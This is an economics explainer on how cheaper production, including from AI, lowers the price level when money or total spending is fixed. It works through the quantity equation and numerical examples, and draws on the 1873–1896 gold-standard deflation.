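# AI and falling prices: how cheaper production lowers the price level when the money supply is fixed

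## Money, goods and the price level

The price level is the average of all money prices in an economy. Statisticians track it with indexes such as the consumer price index, which covers what households buy, and the GDP deflator, which covers everything a country produces for final use. The purchasing power of money, or what one unit of money buys, is the inverse of the price level, so when the price level halves, a dollar buys twice as much.

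Advances in artificial intelligence have revived an old question. If machines make almost everything cheaper to produce, why would money buy more, and why has it usually bought less? *How Does Productivity Affect Inflation, Jobs and Pay?* (2026), an explainer from the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks, describes why growing productivity from generative AI could help push inflation down. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* reports an increase that left a dollar buying about 18 percent less at the end of that period than at the start. Whether prices rise or fall depends on how much money people spend as goods get cheaper to make.

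### Falling prices, slower inflation and relative prices

Inflation is a rise in the price level, and deflation is a fall. Disinflation is a slowdown in inflation, when prices still rise but more slowly. For example, if inflation drops from 4 percent one year to 2 percent the next, money is still losing purchasing power. People who call a technology "deflationary" sometimes mean only that it slows inflation.

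A relative price is the price of one good compared with the prices of others, and it can fall while the price level rises. Suppose a haircut and a translated page both cost 10 units of money, and ten years later the haircut costs 15 and the page still costs 10. The average price has risen, but the price of the page relative to the haircut has fallen by a third.

New technology tends to affect prices first in the industries that adopt it. Productivity is output per hour of work (labour productivity) or per unit of labour and capital together (total factor productivity). According to the St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026), industries with unusually strong productivity growth have seen relative declines in producer price inflation, the rate at which the prices sellers receive go up. This comparison between industries doesn't show whether average prices fall, because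 prices elsewhere may rise enough to make up the difference.

### The quantity equation

Economists connect money, goods and the price level with the quantity equation. The American economist Irving Fisher (1911), in *The Purchasing Power of Money*, gave it its modern form, starting from a single purchase. Someone buys ten pounds of sugar at 7 cents a pound and hands over 70 cents, so the money paid equals the quantity multiplied by the price. Fisher then added up every purchase that a community makes in a year. One side of the sum is all the money that changed hands, which comes to more than the stock of money, because the same coin pays for several purchases. The other side is all the goods sold, each multiplied by its price. In today's notation:

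MV = PY

In the equation MV = PY, M is the quantity of money and P is the price level. Y is real output, the quantity of final goods and services the economy produces in a year. V is velocity, the average number of times a unit of money is spent on final output in a year. Each side equals total spending on final output, which economists also call nominal income. Fisher's version used T, the volume of all transactions, instead of Y. The version with Y became usual once governments began to publish national accounts.

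Humphrey (1984), in *Algebraic Quantity Equations Before Fisher and Pigou*, traced algebraic versions of this reasoning back to the 1690s. In 1771 the British writer Henry Lloyd proved the case that matters most for AI, that if the quantity of goods grows by a factor y while the stock of money stays the same, prices fall to 1/y of their old level. Lloyd left out velocity, in effect assuming that the whole stock of money bought the whole stock of goods in one exchange. The German writer Claus Kröncke added velocity in 1804, and his compatriot Joseph Lang wrote down all four variables in 1811.

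As it stands, the equation is an identity. It holds in every economy in every year, so it explains nothing. Statisticians can't observe velocity directly, so they compute it by dividing total spending by the stock of money (V = PY/M), which guarantees that the two sides agree. Some of Fisher's contemporaries dismissed the equation as a truism, and he asked them to withhold judgment until they had read a later chapter. A theory of prices needs assumptions about V and Y that could be false. According to Humphrey, this requires a definition of velocity that does not depend on the other three terms. Such a definition starts from how much money people want to hold relative to what they buy. If they want to hold a fifth of a year's spending, V is 5, which is a claim about behaviour that evidence could refute.

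Textbooks usually assume that V and Y are both stable compared with M. *The Quantity Theory of Money*, a textbook chapter, defends this assumption on the grounds that inflation can run at 10, 500 or 5,000 percent a year, while real output never grows by much more than 10 percent. The chapter shows a Yugoslav banknote from about 1993 with a face value of 500 billion dinars, which bought about $5 worth of goods. No change in the supply of goods could explain prices that high. The assumption is much less helpful for a question about AI, where Y is the quantity that changes and prices may change by only a few percent a year. The argument here depends instead on total spending, MV, staying constant while Y grows.

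### A thousand units of money

Take an economy with 1,000 units of money, each of which people spend five times a year on final output. Total spending is 5,000. Output is 5,000 identical baskets of goods, so the price level is 5,000 / 5,000 = 1. Better machines then raise output to 6,250 baskets, a quarter more, while M and V stay as they were. People still spend 5,000, now spread over 6,250 baskets:

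P = MV / Y = 5,000 / 6,250 = 0.80

Prices have fallen by 20 percent, so one unit of money, which used to buy one basket, now buys 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 baskets, or 25 percent more. As long as total spending stays fixed, the purchasing power of money rises in proportion to output. Money income is still 5,000, so the average person has no more money than before, and the whole gain reaches people through lower prices.

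Individual prices can fall by different proportions. In Fisher's example, a country spends $100 million a year on bread, coal and cloth. If the quantities of all three double and spending does not change, bread could fall from 10 cents a loaf to 5, coal from $5 a ton to $2.50 and cloth from $1 a yard to 50 cents. Some prices could also more than halve while others fall by less, because the equation determines only the average. It does not show how a cost saving in one industry affects that average.

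The example also assumes that people keep working as much as before. Higher productivity lowers the price level only to the extent that it raises output. If machines raise output per hour by 25 percent but total hours fall by 20 percent, output stays at 5,000 baskets and the price level stays at 1.

### The same fall in prices from less spending

The price level can also fall to 0.80 without any improvement in production. Suppose output stays at 5,000 baskets, but people grow nervous and hold their money longer, so that each unit changes hands four times a year instead of five. Total spending drops to 4,000, and the price level is again 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.80. The table compares this case with the first example and with two cases in which the quantity of money grows.

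| Case | M | V | Total spending | Y | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| More goods, same spending | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 6,250 | 0.80 |
| Same goods, less spending | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 0.80 |
| More goods, money grows in step | 1,250 | 5 | 6,250 | 6,250 | 1.00 |
| More goods, money grows faster | 1,500 | 5 | 7,500 | 6,250 | 1.20 |

Economists distinguish productivity-driven deflation, in which prices fall because goods cost less to make and output grows, from demand-driven deflation, in which prices fall because total spending shrinks or lags behind what the economy can produce. A price index cannot separate them, since either can lower it to 0.80, but they affect the burden of debt differently. Suppose borrowers owe 1,000 units in total, fixed before prices fell, and the economy's money income is 5,000. If output grows and spending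 stays the same, the debt remains a fifth of income, but if spending falls to 4,000, the debt becomes a quarter of income.

The nominal interest rate is a loan's interest rate in money terms. The real interest rate is the lender's gain in goods, which roughly equals the nominal rate minus inflation. When prices fall by 2 percent a year, a loan at 3 percent costs the borrower about 5 percent in real terms. If the price level falls from 1 to 0.80 within a year, even a borrower with an interest-free loan of 100 units receives enough money for 100 baskets and repays enough for 125.

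The row with less spending is also more favorable than most real cases would be, because it holds output at 5,000 baskets. Firms that cannot sell everything at the old price often cut production as well as prices. If output fell to 4,500 baskets, the price level would be 4,000 / 4,500, or about 0.89. Prices would fall less than in that row, but people would be worse off because they would have fewer goods.

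### The equation in growth rates

For small changes, economists usually write the equation in growth rates:

price growth = money growth + velocity growth − output growth

If money grows by 5 percent a year, velocity does not change and output grows by 3 percent, prices rise by about 2 percent. If better technology raises output growth to 4 percent, inflation drops to about 1 percent, which is disinflation. If money then stops growing, prices fall by about 4 percent a year. Subtracting output growth from money growth is an approximation, because the underlying terms multiply. If output jumps by 25 percent while money and velocity stay fixed, subtraction gives a price fall of 25 percent, but the exact fall is 20 percent.

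Monetary inflation occurs when spending grows faster than output, as in the last row of the table. Better machines have raised output by a quarter, just as they did in the case where the price level fell to 0.80, but the quantity of money has grown by half, so prices have risen by 20 percent. With the extra money and without the better machines, the price level would have reached 7,500 / 5,000 = 1.50. The machines therefore made prices a fifth lower than they would otherwise have been, even though the average price rose. Money has usually bought less over a century of rising productivity mostly because spending grew faster than output, and central banks today aim for a price level that rises slowly.

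### Which money, and how fast it moves

Any claim about a fixed money supply has to specify which measure of money is fixed. Base money is cash plus the reserves that commercial banks hold at the central bank. Broad money is cash plus bank deposits, and banks can expand it because they credit borrowers with new deposits when they make loans. In Fisher's time, deposits that people could spend by cheque already made up some $7 billion of the roughly $8.5 billion in circulating media in the United States, according to *The Purchasing Power of Money*. Fisher therefore treated deposits separately, which gave five factors: money, deposits, a velocity for each, and the volume of trade. Total spending can rise as banks lend more, even if base money stays constant.

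Velocity can also change sharply. In the St. Louis Fed's *What Does Money Velocity Tell Us about Low Inflation in the U.S.?* (2014), Yi Wen and Maria Arias calculated that the US money supply, measured as base money, grew by an average of 33 percent a year between 2008 and 2013 as the central bank bought bonds, while output grew by just under 2 percent a year. With constant velocity, inflation would have been about 31 percent a year, but it stayed below 2 percent because velocity fell.

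The forecast left out velocity, the number of times a year a dollar is spent on final output. For base money, velocity fell by about three quarters, from 17.2 just before the recession to 4.4 in early 2014. Wen and Arias attribute the fall to a gloomy economy and near-zero interest rates, which left people little reason to hold bonds instead of money. Their explanation is open to argument, but the fall itself is calculated by dividing nominal output by the monetary base, and it shows that a forecast of prices from M and Y alone can be wrong by 30 percentage points.

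The velocity of broad money has been steadier recently. M2, the usual American measure of broad money, consists mainly of cash, current and savings accounts, small time deposits and retail money market funds. The St. Louis Fed's *Velocity of M2 Money Stock (M2V)* divides quarterly nominal GDP by the average stock of M2. It rose 1.5 percent, from 1.390 in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.411 a year later. That rise is too small to notice on a chart of the past few decades, but in the growth form of the equation of exchange it adds 1.5 percentage points to price growth over the year. Output would have had to grow by an extra 1.5 percent to offset it.

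## How cheaper production lowers prices when total spending is fixed

If total spending stays the same while output grows, the price level must fall according to the quantity equation, but the equation doesn't explain how this happens. Firms set their own prices and wages rather than the overall price level, which nobody sets. A cheaper way of making one product at first affects only the firms that make it.

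### From one industry to the price level

Suppose the earlier economy, with 1,000 units of money and total spending of 5,000 a year, has 100 workers who each earn 50 a year, and that wages are the only cost. Twenty translate documents and the other eighty make everything else. Each worker makes 50 products a year, so every product costs 1 unit of money to make and sells for 1. Then new software lets a translator finish 100 documents a year instead of 50.

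A translated document now costs 0.50 to produce. A firm that kept charging 1 would make a profit of 0.50 on each document, but a rival could charge 0.90, take its customers and still earn 0.40. Another could then charge 0.80. If customers can switch and new firms can enter, firms keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 0.50. Firms usually expect this. The American economist George Selgin points out in *Less Than Zero* (1997) that producers often look for cheaper methods precisely because they want to undersell their rivals without giving up profits.

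Suppose buyers keep spending 1,000 units of money on translation, which used to buy 1,000 documents and now buys 2,000. The industry still takes in 1,000, enough to pay the same 20 translators 50 each. Buyers still have 4,000 left for everything else, so other firms have no reason to change their prices, wages or number of workers.

The goods that cost 5,000 last year now cost 4,500, so their price index has fallen from 1 to 0.90. A wage of 50 now buys 11 percent more. Hairdressers get the same rise in real wages as translators, although only the translators have become more productive.

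The size of the fall in prices depends on the price index. Output valued at last year's prices has grown from 5,000 to 6,000, so the quantity equation gives a price level of 5,000 / 6,000, or 0.83. This figure counts the 2,000 documents people now buy, as the GDP deflator does, while the 0.90 figure counts only the 1,000 they bought before.

### Why money wages need not rise

If translators' wages had doubled along with their output, a document would still cost 1 to produce and its price would not have fallen. The economist Arthur Okun, whom Selgin quotes, explained why this rarely happens. Workers can change jobs, so firms in an industry where productivity grows quickly don't have to offer much more than other employers to keep their staff, and firms in an industry where it grows slowly would lose theirs if they offered much less. Wages in different industries therefore tend to rise together,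 and differences in productivity mainly affect relative prices.

American data fit this account. *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus's study of US industries from 1948 to 2001, found that relative prices clearly rose in technologically stagnant industries. We would expect this if employers gave similar wage increases across industries and firms passed on most of their cost savings. But this finding is only about relative prices, and the overall US price level rose over the same period.

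Caratelli and Halperin (2025) model the argument formally in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs*. Households in the model divide their spending equally among industries, and money wages are proportional to the money supply, so wages stay fixed when the money supply does. A firm's cost per unit is the wage divided by output per worker. If productivity doubles in one of 100 industries, the price of that industry's product halves, the other 99 prices stay the same, and the price index falls by about 0.7 percent. Firms incur a cost to change a price, called a menu cost, so a very small gain in productivity might not lead to a price cut.

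### Selgin's price examples

Selgin counted how many prices have to change when production gets cheaper. In the simplest example, an economy makes 1,000 final goods using three inputs. Output of one good doubles, buyers spend as much on it as before, and its price falls from $1 to 50 cents. The prices of the other 999 goods and the three inputs stay the same. If all the goods initially cost $1 and have equal weight in the price index, the index falls by 0.05 percent.

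To prevent that fall, a central bank would have to create enough money to raise the other 999 prices and the three input prices very slightly. The price of the improved good would still fall by a little less than half, so 1,003 prices would change instead of one. A real central bank would ignore a change of 0.05 percent, but similar reasoning applies when many industries improve at once.

Selgin's other example has ten goods and three inputs, all priced at $8. The price index is the sum of the ten goods' prices, so it starts at 80. Productivity then quadruples in making one good and doubles in making the other nine. With total spending fixed, input prices don't change. The price of the first good falls to $2, and the prices of the others fall to $4. The index drops to 9 × 4 + 2 = 38.

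Suppose the central bank wants to keep the index at 80. The most improved good must still cost half as much as each of the others, because it takes half as much input to make. If x is the price of each of the other nine goods, then:

9x + x/2 = 80, so x = 8.42

At the old input prices, these nine goods would cost $4 each. For them to cost $8.42 each, input prices have to rise by a factor of 8.42 / 4, or 2.105.

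| | Starting point | Fixed total spending | Constant price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the most improved good | $8 | $2 | $4.21 |
| Price of each of the other nine goods | $8 | $4 | $8.42 |
| Price of each of the three inputs | $8 | $8 | $16.84 |
| Price index | 80 | 38 | 80 |
| Number of prices that change | | 10 | 13 |

Workers and others who earn their living from the inputs are equally well off in both cases. With fixed total spending, $8 buys about 21 percent of a basket that costs $38. With a constant price index, $16.84 buys about 21 percent of a basket that costs $80. They gain through lower prices in the first case and higher money incomes in the second.

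The central bank also has to raise total spending by a factor of 2.105 to keep the index constant. It would normally do this by buying bonds, which puts new money into the banking system and leads banks to lend more. Borrowers spend the money first, and it reaches other markets later. Selgin argues that this process temporarily distorts interest rates and relative prices. He uses the example to support a productivity norm, a monetary rule that lets the price level fall as productivity rises.

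The exception is when productivity rises equally for all goods. If all ten goods had become twice as productive to make, fixed spending would require ten price cuts, while a constant price index would require only three increases in input prices. Caratelli and Halperin find the same exception in their model, but productivity has never advanced at the same rate in every industry.

### Hawtrey's shortage

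The same reasoning works in reverse when goods become scarcer. The British economist Ralph Hawtrey gave an example in 1930, which Selgin reproduces. Consumers spend £100 million on 100 million units of goods. One group of producers sells 20 million of those units for £20 million, then its output falls to 10 million. If buyers still spend £20 million on the product, its price doubles to £2 a unit. The other producers still sell 80 million units for £80 million.

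Consumers now spend £100 million on 90 million units, so the price level has risen by one ninth. Nobody's money income has changed. The community as a whole is poorer because there are fewer goods, and people bear the loss by paying higher prices.

To restore the old price level, the authorities would have to cut total spending from £100 million to £90 million. Every group of producers would then take in 10 percent less. The scarce product would sell for £1.80 instead of £2, and all the others would sell for 90 percent of their old price, although their production costs had not changed. Firms would have to cut wages by about a tenth or lose money. If wages did not fall, some firms would lay off workers and output would shrink further.

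Hawtrey also considered what happens if buyers don't spend the same sum on the scarce product. If they cut back sharply on it, its producers lose more and other producers lose less. If they can't do without it, they spend more on it and its producers may gain, but at the expense of other producers. In either case, the cut in total spending reduces somebody's income.

### What happens when competition is weak

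In the example of the 100 workers, if one firm owns the translation software and keeps charging 1 per document, buyers still want 1,000 documents. The firm needs only 10 translators, so it lays off the other 10 and makes a profit of 500 a year. If its owners spend that profit, total spending is still 5,000 and the economy still produces 1,000 documents and 4,000 units of everything else, so the price level stays at 1. The owners now receive the 500 that the laid-off translators used to earn.

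If the ten translators find work elsewhere, they raise the output of other goods to 4,500. Because total spending is fixed, buyers have only 4,000 to spend on them, so the price of those goods has to fall to 0.89 and the money wage from 50 to about 44. The basket from the start of the example now costs about 9 percent less, but wages have fallen by 11 percent, so workers can buy about 2 percent less than before. The owners of the software receive the whole gain.

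If total spending is fixed, extra output lowers the price level whether or not firms compete. Competition determines how much of the gain goes to workers and buyers. If firms don't pass the cost saving directly to buyers, the price level can fall only if money wages also fall, which is usually slow and painful.

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. It is 100 percent in the competitive example and zero for the firm that keeps charging 1. Most markets lie somewhere in between. A firm with no competitors would often lower its price somewhat, because cheaper production makes extra sales more profitable. If demand falls along a straight line as the price rises, the most profitable price is halfway between the unit cost and the price at which nobody buys. A 0.50 fall in unit cost then lowers the price by 0.25, a pass-through of 50 percent.

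Many firms set prices by adding a percentage to their costs, so they pass on savings more or less automatically. According to Selgin, Okun concluded from the evidence that prices respond much more to changes in cost than to changes in demand. That supports the assumption that savings reach buyers, but Okun was writing in 1980 about the economy of that time, and AI firms may pass on a different share of their savings.

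### When buyers don't spend the same sum

The examples so far assume unit-elastic demand, meaning that when a product's price falls, people buy just enough more of it to keep their spending on it constant. This is not true for many products. Someone who needs one contract translated a year won't order two because the price has halved, while a publisher might decide to translate its whole catalogue.

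The table shows three possible responses when the price of a document falls to 0.50, assuming that firms compete and workers can move between industries at the same wage of 50.

| Buyers' response | Documents | Spending on documents | Translators | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the same number | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 4,500 |
| Spend the same sum | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Buy three times as many | 3,000 | 1,500 | 30 | 3,500 |

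In every row a document costs 0.50 and other goods cost 1, so the original basket costs 4,500 and its price index is 0.90. Prices depend on the wage and output per worker, which don't change with how buyers respond. So the unit-elastic assumption matters less for the price level than for jobs. If buyers want the same number of documents, ten translators have to find work in other industries.

The price level falls only once the ten translators are producing something else, which takes time. Suppose they are still unemployed and total spending is still 5,000. Buyers save 500 on translation and try to spend it on other goods, which would bring their spending on those goods to 4,500, but the economy can supply only 4,000 of them. If sellers raise prices until buyers have spent the full 4,500, other goods cost 1.125 each and the original basket costs 5,000 again. The higher prices of other goods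 exactly offset the cheaper documents because total output has not grown.

Woolsey (2009), in *More about the Productivity Norm*, objects to Selgin's single-good example. In Woolsey's view, an important part of economic growth is that better technology in one industry frees workers and other resources to expand others, with temporary unemployment as an unfortunate side effect. Prices of other goods can rise somewhat during this shift, even with fixed total spending. Nordhaus found that, outside manufacturing, industries with faster technological progress tended to have slower growth in hours and employment. That pattern would arise if buyers spent part of what they saved from lower prices on other things.

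Woolsey also points out that much technological progress brings new or better products rather than cheaper versions of old ones. If a new product is attractive, people may spend more on it and less on everything else, which makes its price high and lowers other prices. The average listed price might then hardly change, but statisticians would still report a lower price level if they adjusted their index for the better quality. Part of AI's effect may likewise be better products at the same price.

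### Fixed money is not fixed spending

All these examples assume constant total spending, but a fixed money supply does not guarantee that, because rising output can change velocity. People hold money to make payments and as a reserve against surprises, and they tend to hold more as they get richer. They want to hold a certain amount of purchasing power, which economists call real money holdings and calculate as the quantity of money divided by the price level.

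Velocity stays constant if desired real money holdings grow in proportion to real income, but they may grow faster. Selgin cites Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's 1982 estimate that real money holdings rose about 1.2 times as fast as real income over roughly the previous century. On that estimate, a 4 percent rise in output increases desired holdings by about 4.8 percent.

If the quantity of money is fixed, people as a group can't add to it. Each person who wants to hold more money spends less, and prices fall until the existing money buys enough to satisfy everyone. The price level then changes by a factor of:

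1.04^(−1.2) = 0.954

Prices fall by about 4.6 percent. With constant velocity they would have fallen by 1 − 1 / 1.04, or 3.8 percent. Output is 4 percent higher and prices are 4.6 percent lower, so total spending has dropped by 0.8 percent. To keep total spending constant, the central bank would have to increase the quantity of money by about 0.8 percent.

If this small gap continued through ten years of 4 percent growth with fixed money, total spending would end up 7.5 percent lower than at the start. If hours of work and workers' share of income stayed the same, average money wages would have to fall by 7.5 percent too. Workers would still be much better off because each unit of money would buy far more, but employers would have to cut money wages, which workers resist.

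The estimate is old, and banks and payment methods have changed a great deal since. If the amount of money people want to hold rose only 0.8 times as fast as income, 4 percent more output with a fixed money supply would lower prices by just 3.1 percent, and total spending would rise. Either way, a fixed money supply and fixed total spending lead to different price levels.

Falling prices do not always lead people to hoard money, which would reduce velocity further. In an example from Selgin, a machine costs £10,000 and produces £500 worth of goods a year, a return of 5 percent, and bonds also pay 5 percent. Then machines become 4 percent more productive each year, and prices fall at the same rate. The machine still brings in £500 a year, so bonds still pay 5 percent in money terms. Cash gains about 4 percent a year in purchasing power, but bonds gain about 9.2 percent, so bonds are still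 about 5 percentage points better than cash. When prices fall because spending is shrinking, interest rates often fall too, so people have less reason to give up cash for bonds.

Even constant spending does not guarantee constant money wages. As long as workers' share of income stays the same, wages follow a simple rule:

money wage growth = growth in total spending − growth in hours worked

If total spending is constant and the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, the average money wage has to fall by about 1 percent a year. Selgin's proposed rule therefore lets total spending grow with the supply of labour, or of labour and capital together. Wages can also fall behind if workers' share of income shrinks, which is one of the main worries about AI.

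In the framework of *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), automation raises what the economy can produce but reduces the share of income that goes to workers. Because workers spend most of what they earn, this shift may reduce total spending and cause a slump. Expansionary monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom.

An essay by Citrini in early 2026 described a future in which AI replaces so many white-collar workers that spending collapses. In a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin answered that whatever firms produce is also income for somebody, and that this income has to go somewhere. He is right that AI cannot make income vanish while output keeps rising. But the people who receive the income might save more of it, and if interest rates don't fall enough to encourage borrowing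 and investment, output may end up lower. Whether spending holds up depends partly on the central bank.

Some economists have tried to design a system in which a fixed quantity of money keeps total spending steady. Selgin proposes fixing base money, removing most bank regulation, including reserve requirements, and letting private banks issue notes to replace government currency. Banks would then need base money only to settle payments with each other, in amounts roughly proportional to total spending. If people began to spend more slowly, banks would have spare reserves and lend more, and deposits would grow until total spending recovered.

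The proposal depends on a stable demand for reserves, and Selgin concedes that changes in payment technology could make that demand unstable. The fall in the velocity of American base money after 2008 shows how much the link between base money and total spending can weaken under different rules.

The difference between fixed money and fixed spending has confused economists too. *Hayek's Rapid Rise to Stardom*, an essay on the Uneasy Money blog, argues that Friedrich Hayek's idea of neutral money implied constant total spending. Keeping spending constant as it fell in a depression would mean creating a great deal of money, yet Hayek's early recommendations favoured deflation.

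Prices can also fall while total spending grows, as long as output grows faster. Jang's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* describes a scenario from the economist David Beckworth in which advanced AI raises output by 6 percent a year while spending rises by 4 percent. Prices then fall by about 2 percent a year.

### Telling productivity-driven deflation from other price changes

The effects of a lower price level depend on what caused it. Beckworth's *Aggregate supply-driven deflation and its implications for macroeconomic stability* compares how profit margins respond to deflation caused by rising productivity and deflation caused by falling spending. When productivity rises, the selling price falls but so does the cost of each unit, so margins stay about the same, even if wages are rigid. When spending falls, the selling price drops while wages and other costs stay where they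 were, so margins shrink and firms cut output and jobs.

Suppose total spending in the 100-worker economy drops from 5,000 to 4,000 while productivity stays the same. At a wage of 50, each unit still costs 1 to make, so firms that cut their prices to 0.80 lose 0.20 on every sale. If they keep charging 1, they can sell only 4,000 units, which takes 80 workers, and the other 20 lose their jobs. Full employment returns only when the wage falls to 40. According to the NBER's *Good versus Bad Deflation*, many observers blame rigid wages and similar obstacles for the fall in American output between 1929 and 1933.

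Firms are slower to cut prices when spending falls than when their production costs fall. A single firm that lowers its price does almost nothing to restore economy-wide demand, and it risks a loss if its suppliers' prices and workers' wages don't fall too. Selgin argues that a firm with a cheaper production method faces neither problem, because its costs have already fallen and a lower price wins it customers.

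Monetary inflation comes from higher total spending. If spending rises from 5,000 to 6,000 and productivity doesn't change, prices eventually rise from 1.00 to 1.20 and the money wage from 50 to 60, so workers can buy the same amount as before. Until wages catch up, firms may sell at 1.20 while still paying 50, which raises profits and lowers real wages. Firms may also expand output for a while. Beckworth and Horan (2025), in *How Much Did Macroeconomic Policy Matter*, attribute most of the US inflation surge of 2021–22 to total spending, though many economists also give supply problems a large role.

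The table describes the typical course of each kind of price change. The entry for productivity-driven deflation assumes competition, steady total spending and a stable workforce. Two of these changes can happen at once. For example, productivity gains can hide monetary inflation by keeping the price index from rising.

| | Productivity-driven deflation | Demand-driven deflation | Monetary inflation |
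|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Steady | Falls, or lags behind what the economy can produce | Grows faster than output |
| Output | Rises and stays higher | Falls until wages and prices adjust | May rise for a while, then returns to its earlier path |
| Money wages | Steady on average | Fall, often slowly and after job losses | Rise, often later than prices |
| Real wages | Rise with productivity | May rise at first for people who keep their jobs, while others lose their income | May fall at first, then recover as money wages catch up |
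| Profits | Margins stay about the same, though firms that adopt the technology early earn more for a time | Fall, because prices drop faster than costs | Rise until wages and other costs catch up |

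## 1873 to 1896: two decades of falling prices under the gold standard

Between 1873 and 1896, British output grew by about 65 percent and wholesale prices fell by almost a third. Prices also fell in the United States, Germany and France. This was a rare long period in which production became much cheaper while money was hard to create, although both the quantity of money and total spending changed. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall in prices came from cheaper production and how much from scarce gold.

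### Steel, railways and grain

Steel was expensive until the English inventor Henry Bessemer patented a new way of making it in 1856. The Bessemer process blows air through molten iron, which burns off most of the carbon in minutes. Railways replaced their iron rails with steel ones, which lasted longer and carried heavier trains. The railways also opened the American prairies to farming, and steamships took the grain to Europe.

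Suppose a sack of wheat costs 10 in Chicago and shipping it to Liverpool costs 6, so it sells in Liverpool for 16. If shipping falls to 2, American wheat can sell there for 12, and an English farmer who needs 14 has to cut costs or grow something else. Food becomes cheaper in England even though nobody has found a better way to grow wheat. O'Rourke (1997) found in *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913* that falling transport costs sharply narrowed the gap between American and British grain prices, while American and continental European prices converged less. Cheap grain lowered landowners' rents throughout Europe and raised real wages in Britain.

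The gains went well beyond transport. Selgin quotes the economic historian David Landes, who thought no earlier period had produced such widely applicable technical advances. According to Selgin, the real cost of producing most final goods fell throughout the nineteenth century, especially between 1873 and 1896.

### How gold limited money without fixing it

Under the gold standard, a government defined its currency as a weight of gold and promised to exchange notes for gold on demand. The British pound was worth about 7.3 grams of gold. Banks could still create deposits by lending, but a bank that lent too freely risked having to pay out more gold than it held.

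In the 1870s Germany and France in effect joined the gold standard, and the United States returned to it in 1879 after suspending it during the Civil War. More countries now needed gold reserves, but mines produced only about 6 million ounces a year from 1870 to 1893. *Is deflation depressing?* (Bordo and Redish, 2003), a study of the United States and Canada, describes a gold stock that barely grew as demand for it rose.

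Broad money grew anyway. By Bordo and Redish's figures, the American money stock rose by 4.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1896. Output rose by 2.5 percent a year and prices fell by 1.1 percent. In the growth form of the quantity equation, velocity must then have fallen by about 3.5 percent a year:

velocity growth = −1.1 + 2.5 − 4.9 = −3.5

If velocity had been constant, prices would have risen by about 2.4 percent a year. Velocity probably fell partly because banks spread to new towns and more households and firms began to keep money in them. In Britain, broad money rose from 1.9 times base money in 1833 to 4.8 times by 1900, according to *A Millennium of UK Business Cycles* (Ferreira, Mumtaz and Pinter, 2025). Gold restrained the growth of money, but the amount of money that banks created for each ounce of gold could change a great deal.

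### The British figures

Selgin tabulates British income and prices from Friedman and Schwartz's 1982 estimates. The price deflator equals 100 in 1929, and real income is in 1929 prices.

| | 1873 | 1879 | 1896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price deflator | 63.5 | 52.8 | 49.7 |
| Total nominal income (£ million) | 1,111 | 994 | 1,431 |
| Total real income (£ million) | 1,750 | 1,883 | 2,879 |
| Nominal income per head | £34.53 | £28.98 | £36.14 |
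| Real income per head | £54.39 | £54.89 | £72.70 |

Over the whole period the deflator fell by 22 percent. Wholesale prices fell further because a wholesale index covers mainly bulk goods, such as grain, cotton and iron. The average person's money income rose by only 5 percent, but it bought 34 percent more.

Total spending was not fixed. It grew by about 1.1 percent a year, which is the combined growth of money and velocity, while output grew by about 2.2 percent a year:

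price growth = 1.1 − 2.2 = −1.1 percent a year

If spending had stayed at £1,111 million, the deflator would have ended at 38.6 instead of 49.7. Spending would have had to rise by 65 percent instead of 29 percent to hold prices at their 1873 level. The population grew by 23 percent, so spending per person rose only slightly. Selgin notes that this was roughly what a productivity norm would have produced.

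More than three quarters of the fall in the deflator came between 1873 and 1879, when prices dropped by about 3 percent a year. Output grew by 1.2 percent a year and total spending shrank by 1.8 percent a year, so falling spending accounts for about three fifths of the price fall in those years. Between 1879 and 1896, spending grew by 2.2 percent a year and output by 2.5 percent, so prices fell by only about 0.4 percent a year. Almost all of the gain in real income per head came in these later years.

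The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. The deflator rose from 57.8 in 1871 to 63.5 in 1873, the peak of a boom, so it fell by 22 percent measured from 1873 but 14 percent measured from 1871. Nominal income per head fell by 16 percent from 1873 to 1879, though Selgin describes the decline as very gradual. His view that much of the deflation reflected rising productivity fits the years after 1879 much better than the years before.

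American prices fell by about 20 percent between 1870 and 1880, and by about another 20 percent between 1880 and 1896. By Bordo and Redish's figures, real income per head rose by 47 percent in the first period and by less than 5 percent in the second. Much of the fall in the 1870s came from the return to gold. In 1870 an American dollar was worth about three quarters of a Canadian one, and by 1880 the two were equal. Canadian prices were the same in 1880 as in 1870, so American prices fell mostly because the American dollar had gained value.

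### Why people called it a depression

The historian A. E. Musson, whom Selgin quotes, found an overwhelming mass of opinion in the parliamentary reports, newspapers and speeches of the time that times were bad. Later writers called the whole period the Great Depression, until that name came to mean the 1930s. But the statistician Robert Giffen argued as early as 1877 that the common impression was wrong. During these decades, output of coal and iron rose, people consumed more meat, tea and tobacco, and department stores and chain stores spread.

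The period included real slumps. In 1873 banks and stock markets crashed in Vienna and New York after a boom in railway lending. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American business cycles, puts the contraction that followed at 65 months, from October 1873 to March 1879. That is the longest in its records and, according to Progress.org's *Long Depression (1873-1896)*, 22 months longer than the one that began in 1929. Yet output per head grew quickly over the decade as a whole. In *The year the bubble burst*, a review of Liaquat Ahamed's book *1873*, Edwards (2026) points out that industrial production held up in Britain, France and Germany, and that the American slump lasted longer because President Ulysses Grant's government insisted on returning to gold. Another financial panic followed in 1893.

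Some groups lost money even in the better years. Farmers sold grain at falling prices and competed with producers thousands of miles away. Industries such as British iron faced new foreign rivals, whose success caused lasting unemployment in some towns. Debtors also lost. Someone in Britain who borrowed £100 in 1873 and repaid it in 1896 gave back money that bought 28 percent more goods than the original loan had. Farmers with mortgages were hurt twice, because their payments were fixed in money while the price of their crops fell.

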